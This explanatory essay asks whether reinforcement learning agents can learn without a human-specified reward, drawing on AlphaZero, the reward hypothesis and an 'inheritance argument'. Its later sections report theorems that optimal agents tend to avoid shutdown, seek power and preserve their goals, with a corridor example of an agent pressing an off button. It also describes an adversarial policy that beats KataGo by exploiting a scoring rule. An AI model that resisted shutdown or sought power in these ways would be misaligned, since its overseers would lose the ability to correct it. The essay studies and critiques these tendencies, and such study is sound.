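# Can an agent that learns from its own experience do without a human-specified reward?

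## Reward, experience and what counts as specified by humans

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a number called the reward. In nearly every well-known success of the method, from board games to robot control, a person wrote the rule that produces the reward before training began.

Some researchers now expect AI systems to learn mainly from what happens when they act, and much less from text and examples that people produced. Whether such a system could also do without an objective that people gave it depends partly on evidence and partly on what "gave" means. A fair amount of the disagreement seems to be about the meaning.

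### The reinforcement learning loop

At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use an example from a standard textbook, a grid four cells wide and three high with one wall, one cell of fire and one goal cell. The state is the cell where the agent stands, and the actions are moves to neighbouring cells. A transition function gives the probability of each next cell, given the current cell and the move. A reward function might assign +1 to reaching the goal, −1 to entering the fire and 0 to everything else. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing a move in each cell, and learning means changing that policy.

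The agent tries to maximise the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones usually count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, is part of the objective and not just a technical setting. With γ = 0.9, reaching the goal on the fifth move is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and reaching it on the tenth is worth about 0.39, so the agent learns to prefer the shorter route. With γ = 1, both are worth 1, and nothing in training favours the shorter route.

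The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. Values are forecasts of reward, and the agent improves them with experience. In the standard set-up, the agent cannot alter the rule that produces the reward. A program that evaluates its own position is therefore not necessarily setting its own goal.

States, actions and transitions describe how the environment responds to anything the agent might do, but they don't include reward. Abel and colleagues call this description, without a reward function, a controlled Markov process. In the grid, one can write down every transition probability without knowing whether the agent should head for the goal or the fire. The goal cell is called that only because the designer put the +1 there. If the designer swapped the +1 and the −1, an agent trained in the same grid would learn to enter the fire.

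The same paper splits the work of a designer, Alice, into two jobs. She first decides what task she wants done, then expresses it as a reward function, and perhaps a discount factor, that will get a learning agent, Bob, to do it. The second job can fail even when the first has gone well. Abel and colleagues proved that no reward function can capture certain tasks if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In one of their cases, the agent has two actions in each of two states, and Alice will accept any policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward function that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes the forbidden one equally good too. Alice can avoid this by letting the acceptable policies differ in value, but then her reward ranks policies among which she had no preference.

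Moving the reward inside the agent doesn't necessarily change who specified it. Researchers usually treat reward as part of the environment so that the agent can't rewrite it at will. In another line of work, the agent computes its reward internally from what it observes. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) compares the two approaches. An external reward lets researchers compare several agents on the same measure, while an internal one means that whoever builds the environment doesn't also have to design a reward. But in the internal version, an outer loop of evolutionary optimisation constructs the reward function, so the agent still can't modify it within its own lifetime.

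### Experience, human text and human judgement

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton define experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system.

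Large language models first learn from human data instead of their own experience. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing, so the right answer at each point is whatever a person happened to write next. Developers commonly follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and people pick the one they prefer. A second network learns to predict those preferences, and the model then trains to get high scores from that network. The model is learning from its own answers at this stage, but the reward is still a human opinion or a learned imitation of one.

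Silver and Sutton object that the rater in this arrangement judges an answer before anyone has seen its consequences, and they would rather take rewards from measurements of the environment. They acknowledge that people would still play a part, because experience and human data are not exact opposites. A dog, for example, learns entirely from experience, but people are part of what it experiences.

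Common training methods differ in who produces the data and, separately, in who decides what counts as doing well.

| Training method | Where the data come from | What counts as doing well |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text | Human writing | Predicting the human text |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | The model's own answers | Human preferences between answers |
| AlphaProof | Human proofs at first, then its own | The proving system accepts the proof |
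| AlphaZero | Its own games | The result under the rules of the game |

People disappear from the middle column as one reads down. It is much less clear that they disappear from the right-hand one.

### Five places where a designer can choose

A designer can influence what training pushes an agent towards at five places.

1. **The reward values.** These are the points that each outcome or event earns, together with the discount factor that weights them over time. Mathewson recounts how Sony AI's developers first rewarded a car-racing agent for its progress around the track. The agent learned to follow fast opponents, which paid well and avoided collisions, and the developers added a reward for overtaking.
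2. **The test of success.** Some rule has to decide whether the pole has fallen, whether the program passes its tests, or who has won. The points can be trivial while the test is not.
3. **A task-independent formula.** A designer can leave the task out altogether and reward something like the agent's own prediction error, with the same formula in every environment.
4. **The process that selects the formula.** Instead of writing a reward function, a designer can run a search or a simulated evolution over many candidates and keep those whose agents do best by some higher-level measure. The designer then picks the measure and the range of candidates.
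5. **Everything around the reward.** This covers the environment, the architecture, the starting data and the choice of which runs to keep. A researcher who trains twenty agents and continues with the one that behaves most interestingly has applied a criterion, whether or not it appears in the code.

An objective is human-specified in the narrow sense if people wrote the reward for the task (the first place) or the test of success that produces that reward (the second). It is human-specified in the broad sense if people made a choice at any of the five places.

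Both senses are worth keeping because they address different worries, though each is open to an objection. The broad sense risks being empty, since somebody built the computer and hardly any artificial agent could be free of human choices. The narrow sense can seem evasive, because a person who installs prediction error as a reward has surely influenced what the agent ends up doing.

The narrow sense concerns the work of specifying rewards. Mathewson's concern is that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world, which nobody programmed, if a person has to write a reward function for every new task. Writing one can take considerable work. For OpenAI's agents that played the video game Dota 2, people who knew the game well chose a set of signals and weighted them by hand. When the team tried rewarding only wins and penalising only losses, training was an order of magnitude slower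 and stalled for a while in the middle. A reward formula that worked everywhere would remove the need to write a new one for each task, even though a person wrote the formula.

The broad sense of "specified by humans" covers human influence on how the agent turns out. It matters when asking who is responsible for the agent's behaviour, or who could have made it different. An agent with no human specification in the narrow sense could still have a great deal in the broad sense.

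### Three claims that sound alike

A description of an agent as learning "without a reward", or "from its own reward", can mean at least three things.

Doing without a human-specified reward can mean that the agent uses no reward. The agent explores, stores what it saw, and perhaps builds a world model, which is a learned predictor of what will follow from its actions. Mathewson mentions a version in which agents first collect data without a reward function and then compute good policies for a whole collection of reward functions. These agents do without reward only while collecting data, because somebody or something has to supply the reward functions for the later phase.

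A different claim is that the agent computes its own reward by a fixed formula. Suppose the reward at each step is the squared distance between the state the agent predicted and the state it then observed. This reward depends on the agent's own network, so two agents in the same room can receive different rewards for the same movement. But a programmer wrote the formula, and it doesn't change as the agent learns.

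The strongest claim is that the agent chooses the reward formula, by writing a reward function or revising the one it started with. Evidence that an agent computes its own reward does not support this claim, though the two are easily confused because in both cases the reward "comes from the agent". The claim also leaves open what criterion the agent used to choose between formulas, which leads some critics to conclude that every learning agent inherits its objective.

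Which claim applies can usually be determined from the training code. If the policy update uses no reward, the agent learns without one. If it does use a reward, some line of code computes it, and what remains to be checked is whether anything the agent does can change that line.

### AlphaZero as a test case

The early versions of AlphaGo, which beat the professional Go players Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, first learned to imitate expert moves, although people often cite DeepMind's game-playing programs as systems that learned with no human input. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind dropped the human games. Their program AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. They also trained a network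 of the same design to predict expert moves. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training.

AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) found in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it surpassed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. It lost no games in a 100-game match against Stockfish.

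So human games were unnecessary, and even a handicap. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) is accurate on that point, but it also notes that AlphaGo Zero started with knowledge of the rules, which is a substantial human contribution.

AlphaZero's network takes a board position s and returns two things: a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, between −1 and +1. Before each move the program runs 800 simulated continuations, guided by the network, and this search yields a better set of move probabilities, π. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then determine the outcome z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

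l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search found, and the third keeps the weights small.

Silver and colleagues write that AlphaGo, trained this way, "becomes its own teacher". This fairly describes the second term, since the target π comes from the program's own search. But the search favours moves that lead to high v, which is a forecast of z. When a simulated continuation reaches the end of a game, the program scores it directly by the rules. Everything the program teaches itself therefore traces back to z, a reward it does not supply itself. If the sign of z were reversed in both search and training, the same AlphaZero code, with the same board and legal moves, should produce a superhuman player of losing chess.

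Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) ran a milder version of that experiment in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, retraining AlphaZero from scratch under nine altered sets of chess rules. Most of the alterations change which moves are legal, for instance by banning castling, and so change the transitions. One alteration changes only the score of a final position. In ordinary chess, the game is a draw by stalemate if the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. Under the altered rule, the player who forces stalemate wins.

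Of the decisive games that AlphaZero then played, 37.2% ended in stalemate. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this figure is inflated, because AlphaZero often stalemated an opponent it could have checkmated. Both endings now earned a reward of +1, so training favoured neither. They also trained the program without discounting, so a faster win earned no more than a slower one. In the variant that lets players capture their own pieces, AlphaZero occasionally took its own queen in positions it was already winning.

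No fact about the board determines what stalemate should be worth, either. In Shatranj, an older form of the game, it counted as a win. The designers also chose to score a draw as 0. Because this is halfway between a win and a loss, the program should give up a certain draw for a gamble only if it would win more than half the time. If they had scored a draw as −0.5, a chance of winning above one in four would have been enough, and AlphaZero would presumably have learned a riskier style of chess.

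The human contribution is harder to see in Go. Mathewson points out that a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing looks very simple, but the winner is not always clear, so somebody had to choose an approximation. Human players end a game by passing in turn, often with doomed stones still on the board, and agree which stones are dead. A program that starts from random moves has no such understanding. Silver and colleagues explain that Chinese, Japanese and Korean scoring are all ill-defined if a game stops before the players have resolved the borders of their territory.

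They therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp–Taylor scoring, a convention common in computer Go. It treats every stone left on the board as alive, and each player scores their own stones plus the empty points that connect only to those stones. They also cut games off after 722 moves. For the evaluation matches, they switched to Chinese rules. The designers thus chose both the rules used to train the program and the slightly different rules used to judge it.

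The conventions agree about most games, but a determined opponent can find the ones where they do not. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) — 

a study of attacks on KataGo, a strong open-source Go program — describes one. The attacking program plays so badly that human amateurs beat it. It lures KataGo into passing at a moment when the attacker has more points under Tromp–Taylor rules, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. The attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* carried over to versions of KataGo that search very little, so it is weak evidence about how well KataGo plays at full strength. It is better evidence about scoring, because the attacker's wins depend on a convention that counts stones as alive which human players would agree to remove.

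In the narrow sense, then, AlphaZero's objective is plainly human-specified, because people chose the values +1, 0 and −1 and wrote the test that yields them. This would be true even if DeepMind had copied every rule from existing games, because people outside DeepMind wrote those rules. DeepMind also set some of the rules itself. Silver and colleagues stopped chess and shogi games that exceeded a maximum length and recorded them as draws.

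In the broad sense, humans also specified the grid-shaped input, the search settings and, for AlphaGo Zero, a rule about which networks to keep. Under that rule, a new network took over generating training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually, which removed one human choice but did not change the reward.

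DeepMind's learning procedure carried over from Go to chess almost unchanged, but people had to define winning for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls it surprising that one architecture could play Go, chess and shogi. This is a surprising fact about learning, but DeepMind trained a separate instance for each game. Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge built into AlphaGo Zero, which they said would have to be replaced for the program to learn a different game. The rules and the scoring come first on that list.

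## The argument that every learning agent inherits its objective

The inheritance argument holds that every artificial agent gets its objective from the people who built it, even if it trains entirely on its own experience. Mathewson states the conclusion as "Where does reward come from? Humans." AlphaZero, for example, found its own way to win, but people had defined what counted as a win.

The argument rests mostly on observations of practice. In Cart Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent slides a cart left and right to keep a pole upright, people designed the physics, decided that balancing longer was better, and wrote the code that computes the reward. Mathewson knows of no reinforcement learning environment where the reward didn't come from people, but attributes this largely to history and convenience. Asked whether reward will always come from humans, Mathewson answers "perhaps,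 but not necessarily."

The inheritance argument aims to show something stronger, that it could not be otherwise. It has four premises.

1. Experience alone does not rank behaviours.
2. A learning rule that steers behaviour consistently applies some ranking.
3. An agent that picks its own ranking needs a prior criterion for picking. It may have picked that criterion too, but the regress ends in one it did not pick.
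4. In a built system, the designers supply that one.

A small example is enough to prove the claim about experience. The claim about designers is the one most open to doubt.

### A corridor with three cells

An agent starts in the left cell of a corridor with three cells: left, middle and right. At each step it moves one cell in either direction or stays where it is. Moves never fail, and the discount factor is 0.9.

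Each of three reward functions gives 1 for every step that ends in one particular cell and 0 for every other step. An agent that reaches the rewarded cell on its first step and stays there receives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The right cell is two moves away, so if it is the rewarded cell, the first reward is discounted to 0.9 and the total is 9. On the way there, the agent passes through the middle cell once, which gives it 1 if that cell is the rewarded one.

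| Policy | Left cell pays | Middle cell pays | Right cell pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the left cell | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the middle and stay | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Go to the right and stay | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each column has a different best policy, although the cells, the moves and their results are the same in all of them. An agent could explore the corridor until it knew everything about it and still not know which column applies.

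Each row of the table can also be read as a count of how many times that policy puts the agent in each cell, with later visits discounted. These counts are facts about the corridor, and the agent can learn them from experience. The value of the policy is the sum of the counts, each multiplied by the reward for its cell, but the corridor doesn't supply those rewards.

In larger environments too, whenever two policies lead to different visit counts, some reward function makes the first better and another makes the second better. Subtracting one policy's row of visit counts from the other's gives such a reward. In the corridor, the row for going to the middle minus the row for going to the right gives rewards of 0, 9 and −9 for the three cells, under which the middle policy is worth 90 and the right policy −72. Reversing the signs makes the right policy better. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*,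 proves a similar result for single decisions by any rational agent. If two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires make the first more rational, and infinitely many others make the second more rational.

Even when an experience looks like an evaluation, as a score on a screen does, something else has to determine whether the agent should raise or lower the score. Someone who had seen only scoreboards could not work out from them that the high score wins at basketball and the low score wins at golf.

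### Rankings that are not rewards

If every cell in the corridor gives a reward of 0, all policies earn the same total, and a learning rule based on reward cannot rank them. A learning rule has to treat some behaviours as better than others to push an agent steadily towards them, but it is less obvious that the better behaviours must be those that earn more reward.

Richard Sutton conjectured that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates this conjecture, known as the reward hypothesis, to 2004. It has been influential enough that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts it among the field's three dogmas.

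Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it holds. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. Four of their axioms come from the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty:

- **Completeness.** Any two lotteries compare, if only as equally good.
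- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome C does not change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if one can assign each history h a utility u(h) and rank lotteries by expected utility. The hypothesis then holds, "trivially" in the paper's word, because one can define the reward for each step as the utility that the step adds. But this reward may depend on the whole history so far, and an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute it.

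An ordinary reward function depends only on the latest step, and for that Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Suppose someone prefers history A to history B by a certain amount. Put the same step t in front of both. The preference must then shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on t and not on A or B. With this axiom added, utility takes the familiar form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

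where t·h is the history h with t placed in front. The five axioms together are necessary and sufficient. The discount factor drops out of the preferences as well, so it may differ from one step to another.

Some easily understood tasks fail these conditions. One, also from Abel and colleagues, changes the earlier task with two states and two actions so that the agent must use a different action in each state. The difficulty is easiest to see if the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. A policy's value is then the sum of the contributions from its actions in the two states. The values of the two acceptable policies have the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, because both totals contain the same four contributions. So if both acceptable policies are optimal, both unacceptable ones must be too. The same problem arises on a grid if the agent must always move in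 the same direction, whichever direction that is. Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state failure to their fifth axiom.

Constraints cause a different kind of failure. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest expected earnings with an expected safety score of at least 0. Plan A earns 1 with a safety score of 0. Plan B earns 3 with a score of −1, so the company must choose A. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the taxi follows the chosen plan or a cautious plan C, which earns nothing and scores +1. Mixing A with C gives expected earnings of 0.5. Mixing B with C gives 1.5 with an expected safety score of 0, so the company now prefers B. This breaks independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that such constrained objectives can break continuity as well.

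A third kind of counterexample is less troubling. An agent that stays in the left cell of the corridor never acts in the right one, so no reward function can favour one plan for the right cell over another. Bowling and colleagues reply that two policies with identical histories achieve a goal equally well. This seems reasonable if goals concern what happens, though a safety engineer might care about the unused plan.

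Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 at a time. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward function could express. The share that a reward function could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, conclude that an ordinary reward cannot express most problems in each of three classes: those with several objectives, those that are sensitive to risk, and "modal" ones, which depend on what an agent could have done as well as on what it did.

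The reward hypothesis holds only under certain conditions, and an objective need not be a reward. The inheritance argument still applies to agents with other kinds of objective. The taxi company specified earnings, safety and a limit, which is more than a single reward would have required. In the two-state task, somebody listed the acceptable policies. Bowling and colleagues consider both preferences held by the agent and preferences held by its designer, using much the same mathematics for each. Their theorem turns preferences that already exist into rewards.

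A harder case is a learning rule that directs behavior without any overall ranking. A rock-paper-scissors player that always switches to whatever would have beaten its own last move goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and no ranking can put each of those above the one before. The premise that a learning rule needs a ranking is therefore too strong as worded. The rule needs something that determines which change to make at each update, whether or not those changes fit a ranking. This weaker premise still supports the inheritance argument, because a programmer wrote the criterion "beat your last move".

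### An agent that picks its own reward

Suppose the agent in the corridor can choose which of the three reward functions to train on. It could pick the one with the highest return, in which case the left and middle cells tie at 10 and the right cell gives 9. But "pick the highest return" is a criterion the agent had before it chose. It is also a rather odd criterion, because an agent that could write its own reward function would give itself a reward of a million for staying where it was.

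Alternatively, the agent could judge the candidate rewards by the reward it already has. If its current reward is for the right cell, keeping that reward leads to a return of 9. Switching to the left-cell reward would make the agent stay at the left, which is worth 0 by its current reward, so it does not switch. More generally, Gallow finds that even if an agent's desires are drawn at random, rationality biases it towards choices that preserve them.

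The tendency has exceptions. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent faces two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing it would make the agent want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one would change the desire back. The agent has no reason to protect its goal, because pressing the left button both serves the goal and changes it. In a sense the agent revises its own objective, but it does so by acting on the desire it already has.

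Taha reports a more ambitious idea from a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas. They suggested that rational intelligence might guide an agent's choice of goals, so that it could adopt goals that bring no immediate reward but serve a larger purpose, as people often do. This leaves open where the larger purpose comes from. Sutton and Haas also observed that basic motivations are involuntary; someone who likes pizza can't simply decide to dislike it. If that is right, humans, like machines, start with motivations they didn't choose, and those of humans come partly from evolution.

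An agent that changes its reward function only to keep pursuing the same task also needs some record of that task to check each new version against. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can be expressible by a reward function in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. An agent moving between such environments would have to rewrite its reward function to keep its task.

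The regress can't go on forever, because a program has a finite length and can't contain an endless list of separately written criteria. It could more plausibly turn in a circle. Mathewson imagines agents that reward one another, or even design one another's reward functions. If two agents did this, neither would set the final standard, and after many rounds it might be hard to say whose standard either was following. But each would need some rule for proposing a reward before it had received one, and the agents would not have chosen those starting rules.

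The claim about the regress therefore looks sound. It shows that the agent did not choose the last criterion, but not that the criterion came from the designers.

### A reward drawn at random

People other than an agent's designers also help shape its reward. Mathewson notes that the job of supplying rewards has moved from researchers to experts in a particular domain, and in some projects to large groups of non-experts. One team built a reward from YouTube videos and their transcripts. Its reward function computes how closely 16 frames of video match a goal described in words, so people who had uploaded videos for quite different reasons helped set the standard.

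A reward can be set by chance. Suppose a program uses physical noise to draw a reward for each cell of the corridor, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and trains the agent on the result. Call the three rewards l, m and r. Staying in the left cell is worth 10l, staying in the middle is worth 10m, and going to the right is worth m + 9r. In 35% of draws the best policy is to stay at the left, in 33% it is to stop in the middle, and in 32% it is to go to the right. The shares differ slightly because discounting favors the nearer cells.

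The claim about the regress still holds here, because the agent did not choose its reward. But the designers didn't choose it either. They could run the same code twice and get one agent that stays at the left and another that goes to the right, and nothing they wrote would explain the difference. The objective is not human-specified in the narrow sense, because nobody specified the reward for the task or wrote a test of success that yields it.

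A defender of the inheritance argument can answer that the designers chose to pick the reward at random. They also chose the range of possible rewards, the discount factor and the division of the corridor into three cells, and other choices could have made the agent likely to prefer the right-hand cell. This is true, but it shows only that the agent inherits its objective in the broad sense. The designers set the odds of each ranking of the cells, and a random draw then determined which ranking the agent got. The designers would determine the ranking too if they inspected the trained agent and drew again whenever they disliked what they saw.

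So the premise about designers is true only in the broad sense. It is still useful to know what such an agent would tend to do, even though the counterexample may seem too easy because nobody would want one.

### What most reward functions make optimal

Adding a button in the left cell that switches the agent off creates a fourth state, "off", which the agent can never leave. Like the other states, it has a random reward, which the agent collects at every step once it is off. An agent that follows its best policy presses the button in about 26% of draws, so it stays on in roughly three-quarters of them, although nobody gave it a reason to value survival. Without discounting, it would press the button in exactly 25% of draws, because it would settle in whichever of the four states had the highest reward.

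Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Like the corridor, their set-up starts with states, actions and transitions but no reward. They ask which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions one could add.

"Most" is defined here by counting the ways to reassign rewards among states. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the corridor's four states in 24 ways, and the off state gets the highest number in 6 of them. Turner and colleagues call such a set of reassignments an orbit. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members agree with it as disagree. When a program draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, swapping the states doesn't change the odds, so the result becomes an ordinary statement about probabilities.

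The result on shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which is the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. If such an agent could settle permanently in any of several states, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Programmers usually represent shutdown as a single inescapable state, so for most reward functions the best policy avoids it. In the game Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to one final state, while moving away keeps thousands of others within reach. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

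A companion result holds for every discount factor but needs a stricter symmetry. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions, which the agent can reach in no other way, and the first region offers a copy of all the options in the second, perhaps with extra ones. Then the first action is optimal for at least as many reward functions in each orbit. Turner and colleagues connect this with power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

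POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best policy from state s, and E averages over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1. States with more options have at least as much POWER under most distributions of reward.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result beyond optimal agents to any decision procedure that can be redirected from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one by shuffling its inputs. A procedure that picks outcomes at random qualifies because the larger set contains more of them, but one that always takes the same action does not.

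These theorems are consistent with the claim that experience alone does not rank outcomes. Although the environment seems to favour staying on, shutdown is optimal for a quarter of the 24 reward assignments in the corridor, and any particular agent has only one reward function. The theorems also depend on what counts as a separate state. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) illustrates this with an environment called Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network.

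Adding ten such sleeping states to the corridor would reverse the result. Without discounting, the agent settles in the best of thirteen states, ten of which are sleeping states, so it chooses to sleep in 77% of draws. A sleeping agent has the same effect on the rest of the corridor as one that has switched off. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems therefore face a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If sophisticated agents would see that the sleeping states are much alike and value them similarly, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, including in the original result about shutdown.

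The designers of a random reward have more influence than they appear to. By splitting one state into ten, they can raise the chance that the agent is dormant from one in four to more than three in four without specifying any rewards.

There are other limits to what these results imply about real systems. Turner and colleagues assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully, and they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. They also show that an action leading to greater POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In a small environment with uniformly random rewards, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that the reward function used in training may not describe the resulting agent's goals.

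The most serious limit is that designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues accept that people usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. Thorstad illustrates the objection with an example. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 has a theoretical counterpart with the two values swapped, but was never likely to become that counterpart. The number of reassignments that favour robbery is little evidence of how likely robbery is, unless we know something about how the person's values, or the agent's, came about.

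Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random, and still finds less support for power-seeking than the theorems might suggest. Such an agent is biased towards preserving its desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but Gallow does not find that it is more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to the power-seeking results and defends what it calls an important kernel of truth in them. But it concedes that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the tendency to seek power cannot be used to predict its choice.

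### Is the argument trivially true?

Given the random reward, the inheritance argument has to rely on the broad sense of "human-specified", which covers every agent that somebody built. One could therefore object that the argument is trivially true. Gallow makes a comparable objection about power. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is useful to every agent by definition. A free supply of birthday candles is useful in the same sense, but it doesn't follow that future robots will collect candles.

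The complaint is correct about the conclusion, but it does not apply to every premise. It is not true by definition that experience fails to rank behaviours. Some people suppose that an agent with enough experience would discover what it ought to aim for, and the corridor example shows that more data of the same kind would not help. The argument is also useful in practice, because when a developer reports that a system learned without any reward from people, the ranking must have come from somewhere, and one can find out where.

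Designers' choices also differ in how much of the agent's behavior they determine. A designer who puts the reward in the right cell determines where the agent will end up, while one who draws the rewards at random determines only that the agent has about a one in three chance of ending up in each cell. Both agents have human-specified objectives in the broad sense, but only the first designer could have predicted what the agent would do, and a yes-or-no answer in the broad sense hides this difference.

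In the narrow sense, the argument is not trivial, but it does not hold for every possible agent, since the random reward is a counterexample. That reward, however, has no connection with behaviour that someone would want. Mathewson expects people to remain the final judges of whether an agent's behaviour is intelligent or interesting, whatever produced its reward. An agent that did something worthwhile with a reward nobody wrote for the task would be a much more interesting exception, and the four premises do not rule it out.

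## Rewards read from the environment instead of human judgement

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose that agents take their rewards from measurements, such as a heart rate or an exam result, instead of from people's opinions of the agents' actions. If this works, an agent could learn something useful without anyone judging its actions, and perhaps without anyone writing a reward for the task. Such an agent would be a more interesting exception to the inheritance argument than one whose reward was drawn at random.

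### Why judging in advance limits an agent

Silver and Sutton object to human raters mostly because raters judge an action before anyone knows how it will turn out. If a rater underrates a good strategy, the agent gets a low reward whenever it tries that strategy and learns to avoid it. Silver and Sutton call this an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, since more training on the same ratings can't correct the mistake.

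In *Richard Sutton*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in 2025, Sutton admires how AlphaZero, in chess, sacrifices pieces for a better position whose benefit comes much later. A club player scoring each move as it was made would probably have marked many of those sacrifices as blunders. AlphaZero could learn them because its reward came at the end of the game and depended only on the result.

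The ceiling is less absolute than "impenetrable" suggests, because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced. Raters can therefore train a model to exceed their own ability, though not reliably beyond what they can recognise. Silver and Sutton write only that advance judgement "usually" leads to such a ceiling.

Silver and Sutton extend the argument from ratings to ways of thinking. An agent trained on the reasoning and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by running experiments and changing their minds, which an agent that learned only from what people already believed could not do.

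### From a measurement to a reward

A grounded reward, in Silver and Sutton's sense, comes from the consequences of an action in the environment. A health assistant could get a reward based on its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor could use exam results, and an agent working against global warming could use measured carbon dioxide levels. An agent looking for a stronger material could use the tensile strength that a simulator computes. Silver and Sutton also list possible signals such as profit, energy consumption, error rates, hunger and "likes".

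Grounded rewards can still be human opinions, as long as the opinions come after the consequences of what is being judged. If someone eats a cake and reports that it was delicious, Silver and Sutton count the report as grounded because it measures the recipe's effect on that person. A pastry chef's opinion of the same recipe before anyone bakes it is not grounded.

A measurement also has to be turned into a reward. The climate agent should presumably get a higher reward as carbon dioxide falls, but commercial greenhouses often pump the gas in to make their plants grow faster. An agent running a greenhouse could use the same model of sensor and get a higher reward as carbon dioxide rises. The readings don't determine whether the reward should rise or fall with them, just as nothing in the three-cell corridor determined which cell should give the reward.

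Somebody also has to choose the discount factor, γ, which sets how much a distant result counts. Suppose a tutor's only reward is the mark in an exam 180 days away, and the discount factor applies once a day. On the first day, the mark counts for about 16% of its full value if γ = 0.99, but only about six billionths if γ = 0.9. In the second case, if the tutor could also earn even a small reward sooner, it would in effect ignore the exam.

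Long delays are common with grounded rewards, and reinforcement learning has a standard way to deal with them. Sutton described it when Patel asked about a startup whose founder waits ten years for the payout. The agent learns a forecast, V, of the rewards still to come, and after each step it computes

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the forecast rises, δ is positive and training reinforces the preceding action, even though no reward has arrived. A tutor whose forecast of the exam mark rose from 60 to 63 after a lesson would learn to give more lessons like that one. This method, called temporal-difference learning, produces plenty of feedback that no person supplied, but all of it comes from forecasts of one exam mark, which a person chose as the target.

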